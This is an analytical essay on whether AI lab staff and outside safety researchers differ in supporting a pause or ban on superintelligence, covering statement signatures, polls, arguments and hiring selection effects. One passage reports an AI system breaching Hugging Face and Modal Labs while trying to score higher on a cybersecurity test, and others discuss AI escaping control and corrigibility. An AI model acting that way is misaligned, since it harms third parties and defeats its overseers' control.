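The best available evidence on support for a ban comes from signatures on the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the institute defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would end only when there was both broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable and strong public support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*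 (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text.

Unlike the pause proposed in 2023, the prohibition would have no minimum length, and it would let companies build AI that falls short of superintelligence. Its requirements are less clear for a lab that is training ordinary models as steps toward superintelligence.

Bengio, Hinton and Russell were among the first to sign. Fortune (2025) reported that the first signatories also included people with no connection to AI research, such as Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The number of signatories later passed 50,000, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

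Very few signers worked at the leading labs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI. It counts none at Meta or xAI, and no corporate leaders at any of the five companies. However, Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai, did sign. The tally doesn't give names or job titles for the 15 employees, so it is unclear whether they worked on safety or capabilities.

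Lab employees clearly did not rush to endorse a ban in public, but fifteen signatures are poor evidence that the rest opposed one. Some may never have seen the statement, or may have thought signing would achieve nothing. Some may have supported a prohibition that lasts until scientists agree on safety, but objected to making it depend on public opinion as well. Others may have agreed with every word but worried about how their managers would react. Lab employees signed the July 2026 letter asking for tools to slow AI development, a much milder request that several lab leaders also signed. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 names on an early copy of the list were withheld, according to akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*.

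Bayes' rule shows how little a missing name may mean. Suppose that 5 percent of the lab employees who supported the prohibition signed it, and that no opponents did. Then 95 percent of supporters and 100 percent of opponents did not sign, so

$$\frac{P(\text{no signature} \mid \text{supports it})}{P(\text{no signature} \mid \text{opposes it})} = \frac{0.95}{1} = 0.95$$

Nobody knows what share of the ban's supporters signed, so Anthropic's six signatures are compatible with very different levels of support at the company. If 5 percent of supporters signed, Anthropic would have 120 supporters, and an observer who thought a particular employee was 50 percent likely to support the ban should lower that to about 49 percent on finding no signature. If half of supporters signed, Anthropic would have only 12, and the observer should lower the estimate from 50 to 33 percent.

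A chief executive's missing signature is more informative than most. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis almost certainly knew about the statement, and they had signed the one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023. Amodei has since rejected a pause in writing, so his position doesn't have to be inferred from the missing signature.

Comparing insiders with outsiders would also require knowing what share of outside safety researchers signed. Although famous outsiders such as Bengio and Russell signed, many less famous ones may have declined. A larger share of outsiders than insiders probably signed, but a count from only one group isn't enough to measure the difference.

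### How the question changes the answer

Two informal polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, show how much measured support depends on what counts as a pause. The first poll offered 21 positions, from subsidizing superintelligence to never building AGI. It drew only 39 votes, which divided roughly as follows:

| Position | Votes |
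|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 5 |
| Pause now in some form | 10 |
| Pause after a particular event or threshold | 8 |
| Other regulation | 12 |
| Neutral | 2 |
| Accelerate AI at a safer American lab | 2 |

Fifteen of the 39 voters, or 38 percent, wanted to stop now or never build AGI at all. Adding those who would accept a conditional pause brings the total to 59 percent, and adding those who wanted other regulation brings it to 90 percent. Advocates and opponents of a pause could both cite this result truthfully, because most voters supported some kind of pause but most did not want one now.

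The second poll asked which personal choices were acceptable, and 27 people voted. Between 67 and 74 percent thought it was fine to work at an AI lab in some capacity, and about half of those accepted capabilities work. The samples are tiny and self-selected, so the percentages are weak evidence about the wider community. But they suggest that people in a community where many want AI stopped may still see nothing wrong with taking a lab job.

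Public polling has the same problem. The Future of Life Institute released a poll of American adults alongside its 2025 statement. Sixty-four percent agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is safe and controllable, while 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Hardin reports that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95 percent is presumably everyone who did not choose the status quo, which would include people who only wanted safety regulations or had no opinion. That group is much larger than the 64 percent who shared the statement's position.

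People who sign the same statement can disagree about what it asks for. Russell described the 2025 statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but simply a requirement for adequate safety measures. Two lab employees with the same views about what governments should do might therefore respond differently, one supporting the statement because they read it as Russell does and the other refusing because they take the word "prohibition" at face value.

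The distinction between unilateral and coordinated pauses is probably the most important one for lab staff, but the surveys handle it badly. AI Impacts specified that all projects would slow together. GovAI's statement said that "AGI labs" should pause, which could mean each lab on its own or all of them at once, and AE Studio's statement didn't specify which kind of pause it meant. Schuett and colleagues noted that it was unclear whether a coordinated pause was feasible. A lab employee and an outside researcher could both oppose a unilateral pause and support a coordinated one. If a question didn't mention the other companies, they might give opposite answers because they had different pauses in mind.

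Amodei and Soares show how much the gap can vary with the question. Going by their public positions, both would probably say yes to GovAI's question about whether a lab should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and both would probably choose slower over faster progress in the AI Impacts survey. AE Studio's statement would be harder for Amodei to answer, because he wants to slow development but not pause it, and his answer might depend on how he interpreted the word "dramatically". Soares would say that every lab should stop now, and Amodei would disagree. A survey of the two could therefore find complete agreement or complete disagreement.

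## What reasons do they give for their positions?

Lab employees who decline to campaign for a ban often accept that the race to superintelligence is dangerous. Many of them disagree with outside researchers about whether a ban could happen, when to ask for one, and how much good a worried person can do inside a lab.

Lab staff and outside safety researchers argued about this at length in September 2025, after Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau posted *Safety researchers should take a public stance* on LessWrong. Nate Soares and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind replied in the comments.

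Bagiński and Buteau wrote to people who had joined a lab to make AI safer but would prefer a ban to the current race. They called global coordination not to build dangerous AI "plan A", and efforts to make the existing race a little safer "plan B". They accepted that someone might work on plan B inside a lab, but wanted that person to say publicly that plan A would be better. They also urged the wider safety community to praise employees who did so and to distrust the motives of those who stayed silent.

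Several lab employees endorsed a ban or a moratorium. One, who worked on capabilities at Anthropic, was about 70 percent confident that a decades-long worldwide halt to progress in AI capabilities would be "a substantial improvement" on the current race, but would probably have preferred a slowdown by a factor of five to ten, with the option of a pause. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to stop it from killing everyone "seems really bad", and wished that people could coordinate not to.

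Others rejected the idea. An OpenAI employee who felt good about accelerating capabilities opposed any general pause or ban on AI, but did not oppose banning dangerous kinds of superintelligence in advance. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind declined to make the statements requested in the post. People chose whether to comment, so the thread doesn't show how common each view is, but it does show that capabilities staff don't all agree.

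### Why some employees won't campaign for a ban

Nanda mainly objected that a ban, however nice in theory, wasn't "remotely politically tractable", and that governments would probably implement one badly. On this view, people with limited influence should use it to support policies more likely to pass. Nanda also doubted that alignment is so hard that every plan within the current approach to AI is doomed.

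Nanda thought he could do more from inside the lab. In his view, a researcher's public call for a ban would achieve nothing if nobody noticed it. If people at the lab did notice, some would resent the trouble it caused, and the researcher would find it harder to persuade them to use safer methods. Nanda believed that his job was good for the world, both through his research and through his influence on particular decisions at the company.

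Another commenter had signed the 2023 pause letter but came to see it as a bit premature. They argued that any pause will probably be finite, so it should come when safety researchers can make the best use of it. In a few years, researchers should have more solid evidence of misalignment and may have AI systems that can do much of the alignment research. Calling for a pause too early could also use up the political will for a later one, because people respond more slowly to a warning after a false alarm.

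The OpenAI capabilities employee added that a pause would deprive people of AI's benefits and create what the field calls a compute overhang. Chips would keep improving during the pause while companies were unable to train stronger models on them. When it ended, companies could leap ahead instead of advancing in small steps. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, then after a ten-year pause a developer could buy

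$$2^{10/2.5} = 16$$

times as much for the same money. A sudden jump of that size would leave safety researchers little time to find problems in one generation of models before the next arrived.

A pause that also covered chips would largely avoid the overhang. The Anthropic employee who favored a moratorium became much more pessimistic about one that didn't cover hardware and better algorithms. But a broader pause would also threaten the chip industry, so it would be harder to get governments to agree.

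The cost in lost benefits depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7 percent of everyone alive. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would have prevented all of those deaths. Counting only people alive today, a one-year pause would still save more lives than it cost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. A 20-year pause would have to cut it by about 15 points. (Counting future generations would favor a pause far more, since extinction would prevent them from ever existing.)

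In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a pause on AI would have a considerable chance of turning into an indefinite ban. An employee who would accept a one-year delay might therefore oppose a law imposing one, because the delay might not end after a year.

### Why outsiders want them to speak up anyway

Bagiński and Buteau doubted that small improvements inside a lab are enough. An employee can usually persuade the company to make only modest sacrifices, which it must make alone while trying to win a race. Those improvements have to outweigh both the employee's own contribution to the race and the reassurance that outsiders take from knowing that good people work there. A coordinated stop would end the race, but nobody can coordinate one without knowing that others would join.

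Soares was more concerned with how policymakers interpret the silence of people at the labs. In his view, many policymakers can't tell whether the race to superintelligence or its danger is real, and employees who never say the world would be better off without the race add to the confusion. A warning that AI is risky could come from someone who wants research money or an advantage over a less careful rival, but a researcher who asks governments to shut down every lab, including their own, is much harder to misread. Soares said several elected officials had noticed that such statements were missing.

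An employee can say that a stop would be better than the race and add that it probably won't happen, which partly answers the objection about feasibility. Soares thought such statements would help even if no stop followed, because leaders who understood the danger would make somewhat better decisions about everything else.

Replying to a commenter who had signed the 2023 letter, another participant pointed out that a person can favor an agreement to end the race without demanding a pause now. The one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 set no deadline, and people could still cite it years later. An equally general statement in favor of coordination might also last.

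Nanda replied that a few more people speaking out would make little difference. He said that Geoffrey Hinton was already saying such things, that lab chief executives were not, and that many safety employees sincerely disagreed with a shutdown. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, could be persuaded to ask for one. Soares conceded that 50 might be hard to reach, but thought that if even 12 respected people at one lab asked for a shutdown, their colleagues would find the position easier to consider.

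Coxon resigned a year later, and Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with the posts and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, citing "the very people building this technology". So insiders' statements can be useful to a politician. But Sanders had already called for AI regulation, so his response is weak evidence that such statements would change the mind of a politician who opposed it.

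### Why a company might race while asking for a rule

Critics often accuse labs of hypocrisy for warning about an AI race while taking part in it. Whether the charge is fair depends on what a lab thinks would happen if it stopped.

Suppose a careful lab has one reckless rival and cares only about avoiding a catastrophe. It might estimate the chance of one as follows (the numbers are made up):

| | Rival races | Rival stops |
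|---|---|---|
| Careful lab races | 20% | 10% |
| Careful lab stops | 22% | 5% |

A careful lab should race if its rival is racing, because stopping alone would let the more reckless company win the race and raise the risk from 20 to 22 percent. It should stop if the rival does. A rule binding both would cut the risk from 20 to 5 percent, so the lab can consistently race today and lobby for the rule.

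In what game theorists call a stag hunt, each side does best to cooperate only if it expects the other to do the same. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who doubts that the other will help does better to chase a rabbit alone. Bagiński and Buteau used this comparison to explain why public statements matter, because each side will stop once it is confident that the other will. The Anthropic capabilities employee reasoned in much the same way. They saw the acceleration from their own work as a downside, but thought it valuable for Anthropic in particular to have influence. They would probably have quit if large fractions of the staff at other labs had felt similarly.

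The prospect of profit can lead a lab to race even if its rival stops. Suppose the careful lab would accept six extra percentage points of risk in exchange for winning the race alone. It would then tolerate a risk of up to 11 percent, and it would face only 10 if it raced alone. If the rival thinks the same way, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, the term used in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each prefers to race whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Statements of goodwill aren't enough to end such a race. Ending it requires inspections and penalties, which both companies would still have a reason to support.

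In 2026 the labs' statements increasingly followed this reasoning. Anthropic's June report on self-improving AI made a slowdown conditional on its peers worldwide agreeing to it and on someone being able to enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Anthropic wrote that without a coordinated slowdown, "we are left with the current situation", in which commercial and geopolitical rivalries draw attention away from the danger to humanity (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

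The logic is sound, but it depends on the table's estimate that the risk rises from 20 to 22 percent if the careful lab stops alone. If the lab's products push its rival to hurry, leaving the race might instead lower the risk to, say, 17 percent, and the lab should stop even if it stops alone. Outsiders can reject the 22 percent estimate and accept the rest of the argument.

The argument also holds only if the lab actually wants the rule. Bagiński and Buteau compared the situation to the nuclear arms race, in which the United States kept building warheads but made clear that it would prefer an agreement and would keep to one. They pointed out that an employee who asks for limits on every company is more loyal than one who asks for limits only on their own employer. Amodei only partly fits this pattern. He wants binding rules that would slow AI down, but he calls a pause undesirable as well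 as infeasible, so his objection to pausing is not only that rivals would carry on.

### Tegmark's two camps

Max Tegmark's October 2025 post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* divides the community into people who consider superintelligence inevitable and want their own company or country to build it first, and people who oppose the race altogether. Tegmark had personally invited the chief executives of the leading American AI companies to sign the Statement on Superintelligence, so those who did not sign knew about it.

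Some readers replied that they fit neither description. One wanted the world to try hard for global coordination and to invest in safety in case that failed, but didn't think a relatively responsible developer should stop on its own. Tegmark's division omits this position, which is roughly that of the careful lab in the table. Others objected to the word "side", which they thought would push people with mixed views into factions.

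*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, written in response to Tegmark, describes two projects instead of camps. Plan 1 is to get countries to stop the race, and plan 2 is to make superintelligence go well even if the race continues. The author is pessimistic about alignment but argues that the plans are compatible, and that someone who expects plan 1 to fail can still say it would be good if it worked. In the author's view, people should oppose plan 1 only if they think stopping the race internationally would be worse than letting it run, not just because they think stopping later would be better still. The post adds that far more money goes into plan 2, so extra effort on plan 1 might achieve more even if plan 2 is the better hope.

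One commenter saw a conflict between stopping the race to superintelligence and making superintelligence safe, because people who believe they can make it safe, and aren't trying to stop the race, have a reason to want their own side to go faster. This is more of a problem for companies than for individual safety researchers. A researcher who studies how to supervise AI doesn't need any particular lab to be ahead, but a lab's plan for making superintelligence safe usually includes building the most capable models.

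An OpenAI employee refused to sign the statement for different reasons. This person argued that superintelligence has no agreed definition and that there is no clear way to separate work on it from other AI research. They also argued that a prohibition would probably lead companies or countries to develop AI in secret, which would be terrible for safety. Another reader liked the requirement for scientific consensus but didn't want a critical decision to depend on public approval, because voters have opposed many things that turned out well.

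Tegmark responded to the charge of vagueness by saying that experts and legislators can work out definitions after the public has decided it wants a ban. That is a fair reply about drafting, since laws often start from a broad demand. But it doesn't address the concern about secrecy, because a precisely worded ban could also drive research underground.

### How hard is alignment?

A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* listed several questions that leave informed people unconvinced by the case for stopping. One is whether very capable AI can be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. Optimists say that current models such as Anthropic's Claude seem to understand the idea reasonably well, and suggest that developers could train models to be corrigible and stop raising capabilities before corrigibility fails. Pessimists expect corrigibility to become harder to preserve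 as capabilities grow.

Another point of disagreement is how suddenly AI will improve. If a single training run could turn a manageable system into an unstoppable one, developers would need to be confident of its safety before they started. If progress is gradual, they can learn from the failures of weaker systems. One commenter knew the pessimists' arguments but was no more than about 75 percent confident in any of them.

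Experiments on today's models can't settle either question, because both sides can agree on how those models behave and still disagree about much stronger ones. Hubinger, whose job is to find a plan for aligning superintelligence, admits that Anthropic doesn't have one yet. That is some evidence against the optimists, but weaker evidence that no plan can work.

People also disagree about the danger of self-improving AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic's June 2026 report warned that an AI capable of improving itself might be only about two years away and might escape human control. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) rejects the idea that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. People who accept that objection have much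 less reason to want any pause.

### Could governments make a pause work?

The Internet Governance Project also argues that a moratorium would fail unless every government and every firm in the computer industry complied, and that many of them don't want one. A moratorium probably wouldn't need such broad compliance. Only a handful of companies can build the most capable models today, so an agreement that bound them and their governments could work for a while. The agreement would get harder to maintain as computing power became cheaper and more people could break it.

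Verification is a more serious problem. An analysis from the National University of Singapore notes that the inspection systems for nuclear weapons took decades to build and still have significant gaps. It argues that states are now far less willing to accept the burdens of inspection, and that competition between the United States and China makes compliance "strategically irrational for either party".

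That last claim depends on what the two governments believe. Each gains by cheating if they see AI mainly as a source of power, but if both thought that superintelligence would probably kill their own citizens, each would have a reason to stop and to make sure the other did. Whether a ban is politically feasible therefore depends partly on what experts tell governments about the danger, so what Nanda and his colleagues say can affect whether his forecast that a ban won't happen comes true.

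Supporters of a halt have drafted an international agreement that would limit the computing power used in training, track AI chips and prohibit research toward superintelligence. They think the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but they concede that the political will doesn't exist and that better methods of building AI could weaken it. Both sides therefore agree that a global ban isn't achievable today, but they disagree about whether people can change that in time.

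### When should a pause happen?

According to *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate, none of the participants was willing to defend a simple six-month pause. One reason was that most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so a pause that short would have added almost no safety.

The argument for waiting is that a pause would be more valuable later. If automated research makes safety researchers ten times as productive shortly before AI becomes dangerous, a one-year pause then would be worth ten years of pausing now. In that case, waiting is the better choice unless it reduces the chance of getting a pause to less than a tenth of what it is today.

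An AI that can automate safety research can probably automate capabilities research too, so the most useful time to pause may also be when progress is fastest and the moment is easiest to miss. If the two-year warning is right, governments that wait for better evidence may have very little time to act. Inspections and agreements take years to set up, so even people who want to pause later have a reason to start preparing now. One Anthropic employee working on capabilities took this view in 2025. They were doing little advocacy at the time but hoped to prepare for a push after a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to alarm the public.

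An incident in July 2026 somewhat supported the idea that accidents can change minds. An AI system breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the cloud company Modal Labs while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, Altman said that the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and later that society might need AI companies to "pace the rate of AI development". One commenter in the 2025 thread had argued similarly that ChatGPT changed attitudes in Washington because people could see what it did, and that this was no evidence that a few brave statements would have the same effect.

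Outsiders also disagree with each other about timing. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo helped found, thinks people can't prevent superintelligence and wants to delay it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That delay would be much longer than the pause proposed in 2023, but it has a target date, which the 2025 statement does not.

### Can safety staff change a lab from inside?

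This dispute is the hardest to settle because nobody can observe what a lab would have done without its safety staff. Nanda described large companies as bureaucracies whose parts often act independently. Different people approve interviews and choose training methods, so a company might restrict what researchers say in the media and still adopt their technical advice.

Bagiński and Buteau asked prospective employees to imagine looking back after some years at a lab, and to consider how surprised they would be to find that they had quit with regret or had settled in and stopped pushing as hard as they had intended. They argued that anyone who wouldn't be very surprised should discount the good they expect to do.

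The labs weakened their safety commitments in 2026, which suggests that safety staff have limited influence, at least when keeping a commitment would hurt the company. But the commitments might have been even weaker without those staff. The best evidence of their influence would be a record of decisions they changed despite significant harm to the company's interests, and labs have little reason to publish one.

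### Do they need to disagree about the risk?

People who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about a pause. In 2023, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* claimed that many people in AI safety privately believed there was more than a 10 percent chance that everyone would die unless AI progress stopped. One reply disputed this, arguing that many of them thought other policies could bring the risk below 10 percent. A person's total estimate of the risk matters less than how much further they think a pause would reduce it compared with the best alternative.

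A simple model makes the point. Let $q$ be the amount by which a campaign raises the probability of a successful global stop, and $d$ the number of percentage points by which such a stop would lower the risk of catastrophe. Then

$$\text{expected reduction in risk from campaigning} = q \times d$$

Two groups of researchers could agree about the danger and still choose different work. Both might put the risk at 25 percent, think a global stop would lower it by 20 points to 5 percent, and believe they could instead lower it by 0.5 points through safety work inside a lab. If the first group thinks a campaign would raise the probability of a stop by 1 percentage point, it would expect campaigning to reduce the risk by $0.01 \times 20 = 0.2$ points, so it would choose the lab. If the second group thinks a campaign would raise that probability by 5 percentage points, it would expect a reduction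 of 1 point, so it would campaign.

Very low estimates of the risk do affect people's positions. The OpenAI capabilities employee thought the odds of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades were tiny, because killing everyone is very hard, few people would want to, and many would work to prevent it as the danger became apparent. If the risk is 1 percent, even a perfect stop can lower it by at most 1 percentage point, and the lost benefits of AI will easily seem more important.

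But people can support a ban without a high estimate. One commenter in the 2025 thread, who had contributed to METR's research, supported a ban without having a very high p(doom), arguing that the number "doesn't need to be very high" to be too high. People can also support a stop while working at a lab. The Anthropic employee who would have welcomed a moratorium lasting decades was still helping to make the company's models more capable.

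## How do joining, staying and leaving sort people by their views?

Lab staff and outside safety researchers could disagree about a ban even if nobody changed their mind. Someone who wants AI development to stop is presumably less likely to apply to a company that builds it, and more likely to leave after joining. The companies also choose whom to hire. Since many people who turn down or quit a lab job work elsewhere in the field, this sorting changes the mix of opinion outside the labs as well as inside them.

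### How sorting creates a gap

Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 500 of them favor a ban (these numbers are made up). Labs attract 20 percent of the ban's supporters and 60 percent of everyone else, so they employ 100 supporters and 300 others. The remaining 600 researchers, including 400 supporters, work outside the labs.

Then some lab staff leave for outside jobs. If 30 percent of the lab's ban supporters and 10 percent of the other staff leave, each group loses 30 people.

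| | Lab staff | Lab staff who favor a ban | Outsiders | Outsiders who favor a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After hiring | 400 | 100 (25%) | 600 | 400 (67%) |
| After departures | 340 | 70 (21%) | 660 | 430 (65%) |

The departures lower support for a ban in both groups, although 500 people still favor one. The 60 people who left are evenly split, so support among them is higher than at the lab they left and lower than among the outsiders they joined. Polls of each group before and after the departures would seem to show support falling across the field, even though the only change was that some people switched jobs.

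The calculation is simpler with odds, meaning the number of supporters for each non-supporter:

$$\text{odds inside the lab} = \frac{500}{500} \times \frac{0.20}{0.60} \times \frac{0.70}{0.90} = \frac{7}{27}$$

The three fractions describe the original pool, hiring and staying. Seven supporters for every 27 others is 21 percent.

In this example, hiring creates a gap of 42 percentage points, and departures widen it only to 45. Departures could matter more over time. If they continued at the same rates every year, with no new hires, support inside the lab would fall to about 9 percent after five years. But Zarkesh (2026), who worked at Anthropic for almost two years, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that few people leave the company.

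Nobody seems to have published the real rates. If sorting were milder, with labs attracting 35 percent of the ban's supporters and 45 percent of everyone else, the gap after hiring would be only about 10 points. So selection could explain a large difference between the groups, but these hypothetical rates can't establish whether it does.

### What a lab job selects for

People deciding whether to work at a lab probably think first about whether the job would do any good and whether they trust the company, rather than about their opinion of a ban.

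Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at the foundation Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about AI systems that seek power or deceive their developers. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) concluded that the company was probably good for the world, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He thought labs were well placed to do some useful things, such as sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting sensible regulation, and that these outweighed Anthropic's contribution to the AI race. He also thought a person could do good work at a harmful institution, so his verdict on the company didn't settle whether he should join it.

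Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 for a similar reason, believing the world would be better off if the people who built AGI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them.

Beliefs like these are compatible with wanting a ban, but they may be more common among people who don't want one. If so, when people with these beliefs are more likely to join labs, support for a ban will be lower inside labs than outside. Suppose half of the 1,000 researchers think lab work does good, and 30 percent of them favor a ban, compared with 70 percent of the rest. Labs attract 60 percent of those who think lab work does good and 20 percent of those who don't, and nobody's view of a ban affects where they work. Support for a ban would still be 40 percent inside the labs and 57 percent outside. That gap is less than half as large as when people sort directly by their views on a ban, but it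 is still substantial.

Sorting by trust in labs could help explain why safety staff and outside safety researchers seem about equally afraid of AI but disagree about pausing its development. Most people in both groups entered the field because they were worried about AI. If those who trusted labs more were then more likely to join and stay, the two groups could differ on policy while still giving similar estimates of the danger.

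Sorting also happens between labs. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a company that presents itself as the more careful of the two, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Worried people may have been choosing Anthropic ever since, which would fit Coxon's impression that its staff take the stakes more seriously than OpenAI's. If so, a survey of "lab staff" could give quite different results depending on how many respondents came from each company.

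People who are more worried about AI, or more altruistic, aren't necessarily more likely to support a pause. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic selects for altruistic people, and that this is partly why the company finds it so hard to slow down. If employees believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Hiring very conscientious people could therefore give a company a staff that is unusually committed to staying in the race.

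Employers do some of the sorting. A lab might turn away an applicant who seemed likely to campaign against it, and a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban might turn away someone who thought a ban was a mistake. How often either happens is unclear, but Carlsmith's job at Anthropic shows that a long public record of alarm about AI doesn't rule out being hired there.

The training programs that bring people into the field may also steer them toward labs. One respondent to the February 2026 survey of safety leaders thought most AI safety fellowships work as internship programs for the labs. If so, many newcomers get their first serious job offer from a lab, and the nonprofits recruit more from people who turned one down.

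### Who stays

A company's average level of concern can fall when its most worried employees quit. People who discuss lab jobs online sometimes call this "evaporative cooling", because a liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape.

The safety community may add to the effect by discouraging people from doing capabilities work. In one discussion, a participant thought most capabilities staff at the leading labs were confused or callous, but still hoped many safety-minded people would join them, reasoning that the teams would exist anyway and that worried members might influence their culture or expose wrongdoing. Another participant, a former corporate whistleblower, replied that one employee can rarely change a company's culture, and expected more of these recruits to adopt their colleagues' views than to expose wrongdoing. Either way, capabilities teams would tend to be less worried than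 the people they could have hired, because worried people either stay away or join and stop worrying.

If departures were the main force at work, though, the longest-serving employees should be the least concerned, because they have had the most opportunities to leave. Samuel Marks of Anthropic has the opposite impression, that concern rises with seniority. Perhaps the company's early recruits were more worried than its later ones, or senior people see more that alarms them. (Marks was describing fear of AI and not support for a pause, so departures might still be removing people who want to stop.)

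Coxon ended the thread announcing his resignation by urging lab researchers to think about what the next few years will be like, and to "call for different conditions" instead of keeping their heads down. He didn't ask his former colleagues to resign too. If every employee who agreed with him had resigned that week, the labs would have lost the people most likely to call for different conditions.

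### How outside researchers are selected

Few people devote a career to preventing an AI catastrophe unless they already think one is reasonably likely. Surveys of safety researchers therefore sample people who are already worried, wherever they work. Outside the labs, researchers' views also affect which organization they work for. Someone who expects superintelligence to be manageable has little reason to apply to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works.

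The names people give their work also sort them. One critic of the February 2026 survey observed that researchers who worry about AI's present harms but don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and would be unlikely to attend a summit on threats to human survival. A survey of "AI safety leaders" will therefore mostly miss them, even though they are experts on the dangers of AI in the ordinary sense.

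Another critic objected that the summit's organizers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, encouraged them to read memos by leading proponents of those ideas, and then presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30 percent of thinking on the subject. An organizer accepted that a summit on existential risk would attract people with a certain outlook, but doubted that the memos had much influence, since attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent and many people had probably answered before reading them.

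This kind of selection almost certainly raised the summit's risk estimates above those of AI researchers in general. Its effect on support for a pause is harder to guess. Critics described pause campaigners as a separate cluster from the one that dominated the summit, so a gathering of like-minded safety leaders might support a pause less than outside safety researchers as a whole do. The survey question about where the field should direct its resources didn't include a pause as an option, and one respondent wrote that it deserved its own category.

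General forecasters, who make predictions about many subjects, tend to give lower estimates of the risk from AI than safety researchers do. Some forecasters who came to fear AI may have switched to safety research, leaving a less worried group of forecasters. That group may therefore not be a neutral benchmark, even though its members didn't choose their work out of fear of AI.

The objection is reasonable, but the bias it describes is probably small. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 forecasters are very worried about AI, and that a third of them move into AI safety, along with 1 percent of the other 700. Of the 107 people who moved, 93 percent are very worried. Of the 893 who stayed, 22 percent are, down from 30 percent at the start. The people who leave can be very unrepresentative without their departure changing the larger group much. The forecasters' calm would be seriously misleading only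 if a far larger share of the worried ones had moved. If 90 percent had, for example, just 4 percent of those who remained would be very worried. Departures on that scale seem unlikely, because forecasting is often a sideline that people could continue while working on AI safety.

### People who joined from outside

A more direct test is to compare what people said publicly before and after they moved between the two groups.

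Carlsmith recorded his views in unusual detail just before he started at Anthropic. He put the chance that advanced AI would destroy humanity's entire future in double digits, and thought Anthropic might play an important part in that. He believed that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the benefits of advanced AI did not currently justify the risk. He wrote that the only good argument for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else would do it anyway.

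He also supported what he calls capability restraint, meaning ways to slow or halt the development of more capable AI, and wanted global restraint until people understood far better how to build superintelligence safely. But he didn't think safety researchers should work only on restraint, because a pause would give time for technical research that somebody still had to do. He didn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own at that point either, though he could imagine a time when it should drop out of the race.

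In the worked example, Carlsmith would probably be one of the 100 ban supporters who take a lab job. He thought he was "substantially more worried" about misaligned AI than the typical Anthropic employee or leader. If he was right, hiring him made the company's staff slightly more worried on average.

He also considered whether the job might change his views. He described people as "epistemically permeable", so he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with his new colleagues. But he declined to promise that he would never move toward his colleagues' opinions, because they might be right. That is sensible, but if his views did shift, neither he nor anyone else could easily tell whether he had learned something or just absorbed the opinions around him.

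Carlsmith published *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) four months into the job. In it he describes capability restraint as one of three things safe development depends on, along with progress in safety research and the ability to evaluate risks. He had set out the same framework in March 2025, eight months before he joined. The job had not made him drop the subject, although four months is a short time to expect much change.

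Christiano's case is less informative. Axios reported that when he returned to OpenAI in September 2026, as a member of its board and safety committee, he warned that "most people could die" if humanity lost control of superintelligence. He joined with serious fears, but the warning doesn't show what he thought of a pause. A director also doesn't work among the staff every day, so even a later change in his views would show little about how being an employee affects someone's views.

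These two cases suggest that fear of AI doesn't keep people out of labs. Carlsmith's case also shows that someone can want the whole world to hold back on AI development and still join a company that is pressing ahead with it.

### People who left

Zarkesh gives the clearest account of changing views. Zarkesh arrived trusting Anthropic's founding idea, began with research on training AI to use computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. Doubts grew in that role, mainly because Anthropic seemed reluctant to make any decision that might cause it to fall behind. Zarkesh quit around the end of August 2026, partly because of a loss of confidence that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

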